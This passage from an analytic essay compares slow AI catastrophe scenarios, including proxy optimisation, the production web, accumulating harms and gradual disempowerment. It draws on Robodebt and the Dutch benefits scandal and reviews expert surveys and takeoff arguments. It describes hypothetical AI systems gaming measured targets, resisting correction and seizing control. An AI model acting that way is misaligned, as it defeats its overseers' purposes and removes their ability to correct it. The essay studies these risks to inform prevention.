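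APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, says that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government kept using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals rejected the method in numerous individual cases during that time. The official inquiry found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, according to extracts in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The inquiry also criticised the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, which should have been an independent check.

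The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement with the victims in 2020. The opposition promised an inquiry and won the 2022 election. The resulting Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations.

The scheme also did badly as a way to recover money. Government agencies spent $971 million on it, and Money magazine reports that nobody knows whether the genuine overpayments they recovered came close to covering the cost of collecting them.

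No settlement could repair the worst harm. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* reports that the inquiry identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, was confident that there had been other such tragedies. In the preface to her report, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, she writes that preventing a repeat will depend on "the will of the government of the day".

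### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. In 2013, the press revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to claim other benefits, and politicians demanded tougher action against fraud. According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, the government then gave the tax office €25 million for extra checks and expected it to recoup that amount every year by reducing incorrect payments.

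Under an "all or nothing" rule, a small mistake could cost a family its whole allowance. For example, a mother who received €10,000 but failed to pay €200 of her own contribution might have to return all of it. If officials suspected malice or gross negligence, they refused her a personal repayment plan, so she would have to pay about €417 a month for two years. If she couldn't, they could seize her car or force the sale of her home.

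The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Many had to repay thousands of euros, and social workers removed over 1,600 children from affected families.

Officials at the social affairs ministry warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a very harsh penalty for parents who hadn't known the rules. Victims wrote to the minister that December. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, but the junior minister responsible at first considered this an isolated case. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it rejected the rule, more than six years after the officials' warning.

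The cabinet resigned in January 2021 over the inquiry's findings. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the election two months later, and he stayed in office.

A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concluded that the cabinet, parliament and courts had all failed, and that the underlying patterns "persist to this day". Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reported that, in the month the inquiry was published, one couple was still trying to get their children back from foster care.

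NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relays a newspaper's finding that the finance ministry also compensated at least 20,000 people who weren't really victims. At €30,000 each, that would total about €600 million.

### How much of this was AI?

Robodebt used no AI in its central calculation. The arithmetic was simple enough to do on a pocket calculator, but automating it produced hundreds of thousands of false debts.

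The Dutch tax office used a machine-learning model that learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It picked out suspicious applications using several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The data protection authority later found the use of citizenship discriminatory. But officials manually checked the applications the model selected. When they suspected a childcare organisation, they also stopped payments to whole groups of parents before investigating any of them individually. Politicians had written the law, and officials and judges applied it more harshly than it required.

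We can therefore learn much more from these cases about governments that pursue a target and ignore complaints than about advanced AI. The cases also suggest that human checks offer limited protection when the checkers expect to find fraud.

### What the two cases mean for the argument

Jedlička is right that people fight back. Victims, lawyers, public servants and ombudsmen objected to one or other of the schemes, and both governments eventually had to abandon the harmful practices. But public opinion also helped create the problem. The Dutch House of Representatives inquiry found that MPs and journalists had pushed for the hard line. Officials who expected fraud treated honest mistakes as fraud, and the money they recovered gave them a reason to look for more. This resembles the bank run in Jedlička's account of interpretation, except that here people's beliefs made the harm worse.

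The delays matter more for Kasirzadeh's scenario. Two rich democracies with independent courts took roughly three and six years to stop a harm after clear warnings. If AI caused ten failures like these at once, the same courts and parliaments would have to deal with all ten. Neither case shows that one failure makes a country slower to correct the next, which her scenario requires. Similar failures may also remain undiscovered, so the known corrections could give too hopeful a picture.

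The victims had little economic power, since people who depend on benefits can't put pressure on a government by going on strike, yet the courts eventually protected them. This counts somewhat against the idea that institutions look after only those they need. Voters helped less consistently. Australians elected a government that had promised an inquiry, but only after the court had ruled against the scheme, and Dutch voters kept the prime minister in office.

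Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the bodies that corrected these schemes all depended on people. Judges heard the cases, officials carried out the rulings, and MPs questioned ministers under oath. A government that had automated those jobs might find it easier to ignore a victim. If the Dutch court had trained an AI judge in 2018 on its own past decisions, the system would have learned to apply the all-or-nothing rule, and it might have gone on rejecting parents' appeals after human judges would have changed their minds.

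## How the scenarios compare

An AI judge that kept rejecting parents' appeals would fit several of the scenarios. Christiano would say it was pursuing a poor measure of justice. Kulveit and colleagues would emphasize that it had replaced human judges, and Kasirzadeh would see another weakened institution. The scenarios can overlap in this way even though they depend on different assumptions.

| | Christiano: optimising what can be measured | Critch: production web | Kasirzadeh: accumulating harms | Critch: industrial dehumanisation | Kulveit and colleagues: gradual disempowerment |
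|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people lose | Influence over the future, and perhaps welfare | Control of companies, then their lives | A society that can recover from shocks | An economy that serves them, then their lives | Influence, and perhaps necessities |
| What drives the loss | Pursuit of proxies | Competition among automated companies | Many lesser harms, then a shock | Growth of industries that serve machines | Institutions that no longer need people |
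| Do AI systems disobey anyone? | They meet targets but defeat the purpose | Disputed between Critch and Christiano | Not necessarily | No | Not necessarily |
| Must some people accept the outcome? | No | No | No | Yes, 1–10% of humanity | No |
| Timescale | Perhaps 3 to 30 years, with a brief final phase | From about a year upwards | About a decade, in an illustrative story | Extinction mostly by 2050 | No fixed period |
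| Possible early sign | Official scores improve but independent checks don't | Automated companies trade mostly with each other | Recovery from similar shocks takes longer | Data centres get power that homes need | Strikes cost employers and governments less |

Only industrial dehumanisation requires people who knowingly accept human extinction. In the other four scenarios, everyone could want humanity to survive, including the criminals and spies in Kasirzadeh's story. The early signs are only suggestive because they can have other causes. For example, old power lines could also slow a country's recovery from blackouts.

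### What better alignment would change

If engineers solved intent alignment, Christiano's scenario would become much less likely. A police chief who wanted fewer burglaries would have a system that warned her when the crime figures became misleading. A chief who only wanted good figures could still get them, but residents could ask their own AI systems to investigate.

The production web would become less likely too, since Critch agreed with Shah that it needs failures of both alignment and coordination. The effect on accumulating harms would be mixed. Automated traders might cause fewer crashes, but obedient AI would help a criminal write more convincing fake messages and a government spy on its critics.

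Better alignment would leave the industrial dehumanisation and gradual disempowerment scenarios largely unchanged, because obedient systems would still help employers replace their staff. It might even speed up this replacement, because employers would hand over work sooner to systems they could trust.

Other precautions might also work better against some of these dangers than against others. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe within five years, first if governments and companies added no new precautions and then if they took practical, cost-effective ones.

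With such precautions, the estimate for reckless competition among AI developers and states fell from about 17% to 7%, while the estimate for AI concentrating power and wealth fell only from 18% to 11%. One expert said that the organisations building AI are often best placed to profit from it, which makes the concentration hard to reverse.

The difference is suggestive, but the experts may have had different precautions in mind. Each rated only the risks they knew about, so the two estimates also come from partly different groups. The study counts a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a "catastrophe", and a rich country could survive such a loss without permanently losing influence.

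### When is a loss of influence permanent?

In their October 2026 analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki say permanent disempowerment requires that people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to get it back. Relying heavily on AI doesn't meet this standard.

To have meaningful influence without supervising every decision, people need institutions that let them shape the most important goals, challenge decisions and change how AI is used.

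If a parliament lets an AI system write the national budget and approves every draft for 20 years, the parliament has little influence over the budget in practice. But it can regain that influence within a year if it can reject a draft, buy a different system and call on officials who still know how to write a budget.

In a worse case, the officials have retired, no other supplier exists, and the same system pays the hospitals' bills. The parliament has the same legal powers, but it can't use them without closing hospitals. Even this loss might not be permanent, because the country could train new officials over ten years. Someone who claims that it is permanent has to explain why the training would fail. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society that hasn't recovered by a particular date may still recover later, and that a low chance of recovery is different from no chance.

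The scenarios explain the second condition in different ways. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems resist correction. In the production web, companies fortify their facilities, and people depend on those companies for necessities. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the institutions people might use to recover would weaken together. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in the collapse of civilisation, so she needs to show that the survivors couldn't rebuild, even with different institutions and technology from today's.

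These outcomes can also overlap, which makes it hard to calculate a total risk. Suppose extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of influence each have a 10% chance. The chance of at least one would be 10% if they could only happen together, and 30% if no two could happen together. We can't tell from the separate estimates alone where the total lies between these limits.

### What researchers have thought

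Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked researchers which route to catastrophe they found most likely. In August 2020, they sent an online survey to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and then estimate the probability of each of these explanations:

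- A single hostile AI system quickly became able to dominate the world.
- Many AI systems learned to seek influence and later failed catastrophically, as in Part II of Christiano's essay.
- AI systems pursued easily measured goals, as in Part I, and people permanently lost "some influence over the future".
- Humans fought a war that wouldn't have been catastrophic without AI.
- Someone deliberately misused AI in another way.
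- Something else happened.

The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "something else". The averages were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "something else".

Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. Almost two-thirds of them gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10% or less, yet every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The middle half of the answers spanned as little as 15 percentage points for one scenario and as much as 31 for another. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median confidence rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

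The survey records what a small group thought six years ago. It covered only one of the five slow scenarios because the other four hadn't been published yet. Losing "some" influence is also a less severe outcome than Sienicki and Sienicki's permanent disempowerment. In the comments under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the researchers acknowledged that the scenarios weren't cleanly separate and told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

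Newer surveys use different questions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed AI safety experts about how AI might cause an existential disaster. Takeover by misaligned AI was the most common answer, but some experts stressed gradual disempowerment, extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions.

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. About 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 24% chose concentrated power, and 22% chose the loss of a shared sense of reality. Slow social changes rank high among the experts' worries, but the researchers warn that their scale may measure sudden disasters better than gradual shifts. The five-year limit also excludes most of the period in which a slow decline might become permanent.

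AI researchers outside the safety field may worry much less about any of these endings. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that only 3% of the researchers surveyed were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. More chose misuse, misinformation or jobs as their main worry. Those who chose jobs may fear the first stage of a slow decline without expecting the later ones.

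In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models for the most likely cause of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Loss of control over AI made up 88% of the answers and competitive pressure 10%. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect what people have written, so they are weak evidence about the future. The categories also don't separate slow scenarios from sudden ones. "Loss of control" included systems that pursue flawed goals too far, as in Christiano's slow scenario, while "competitive pressure" included companies that automate labour until people depend on AI.

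### Could a slow decline run out of time?

Rapid progress in AI might not leave enough time for a slow decline. A powerful system could seize control first, or AI could help people solve the problem while their institutions still worked. The argument is partly about *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

One commenter on Critch's 2021 post argued that the fast versions of multipolar failure are easier to believe than the slow ones. When the systems go wrong suddenly, people have no time to organise, but a slow failure requires them to miss chances to stop the companies year after year. The commenter thought history offered no exact precedent for such a failure, though the response to COVID-19 and the years before the Second World War came close.

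A slower takeoff would therefore make multipolar failure less likely. But the commenter thought it would reduce the danger from a single system even more, because people could catch one misbehaving system while the others were still under control. This table uses invented figures to illustrate the consequence.

| Takeoff | One system takes over | Many systems push people out | Multipolar share of the danger |
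|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30% | 15% | 33% |
| Slow | 2% | 10% | 83% |

The overall risk is much lower with a slow takeoff, at 12% against 45%, but most of it comes from many AI systems. Someone who expects a slow takeoff therefore has good reason to worry less about AI in general but spend more of their effort on scenarios like Critch's.

Forecasts are compatible with both kinds of takeoff. In a February 2026 survey of 59 people attending a summit for leaders in existential-risk work, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. People who attend such a summit usually already believe the danger is serious.

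Researchers in the wider field gave much later and more varied dates in a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Asked when there would be an even chance that machines could do all human work, the middle half gave dates from about 2045 to after 2120. Even forecasters known for expecting rapid progress are very uncertain. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo thought there was a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 10% chance that it wouldn't arrive until after 2195.

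These are mostly forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, and they don't show how quickly society would change afterwards. The summit question was about what AI could do, whether or not anyone had adopted it. Companies might take 20 years to replace their staff with a system that arrived in 2033, or a system that arrived in 2100 might take control within a week. Progress might also stall before companies could do without people. Jedlička observes that the gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress, so they would fail in that case too.

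If AI advances quickly, the decline might speed up too. Suppose that in each round of competition, companies copy whichever rival did best in the last, and that they abandon their human checks over 40 rounds. If each round lasts three months, the process takes ten years, and a country that votes every four years has at least two elections in which to respond. If each round lasts a week, it takes about nine months, and there may be no election in that time.

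The hope that AI would solve the problem in time applies most clearly to misaligned systems. At the February summit, some attendees thought having AI do alignment research was a workable strategy, while others doubted that it amounted to a plan. Even if it worked, it wouldn't make the owners of automated companies share power with people whose work they no longer needed.

### How slow erosion could cause a sudden failure

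Erosion can be dangerous even if people don't lose influence permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that competition could weaken safeguards, and that dependence on AI could leave people with fewer ways to intervene. Both would make a sudden disaster harder to stop.

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that an AI system tries to seize control. If people can stop 95% of such attempts, the chance that one succeeds within 20 years is about 2%. If officials have forgotten how to run the power grid without AI, and the public no longer believes official warnings, people might stop only 70% of attempts. The chance of a takeover within 20 years would then be about 11%.

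A historian might describe the result as a sudden takeover, even though erosion had caused most of the risk. Surveys could also miss the role of erosion. Kauk's models had to choose one main cause, and Clarke and colleagues told respondents not to count a case under the scenario about easily measured goals if it also involved a takeover.

Some early evidence suggests that relying on AI can make people worse at checking it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, discusses this as a risk to human autonomy and describes signs that people who rely on AI tools may think less critically and accept the tools' output without enough scrutiny. That evidence is about individual users, so it doesn't show that a government or an army would lose the ability to supervise its systems.

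A sudden crisis could also speed up a slow decline. After a cyberattack, for example, a government might give an AI company emergency control of the power grid and never take it back. If the company later used that control to block new regulation, people would have lost influence as a result of the attack.

But smaller failures can also make people better prepared, as when a wave of fraud leads banks to improve their security. One respondent at the February summit wanted to prepare in advance so that a serious but survivable crisis would lead to the best possible response.
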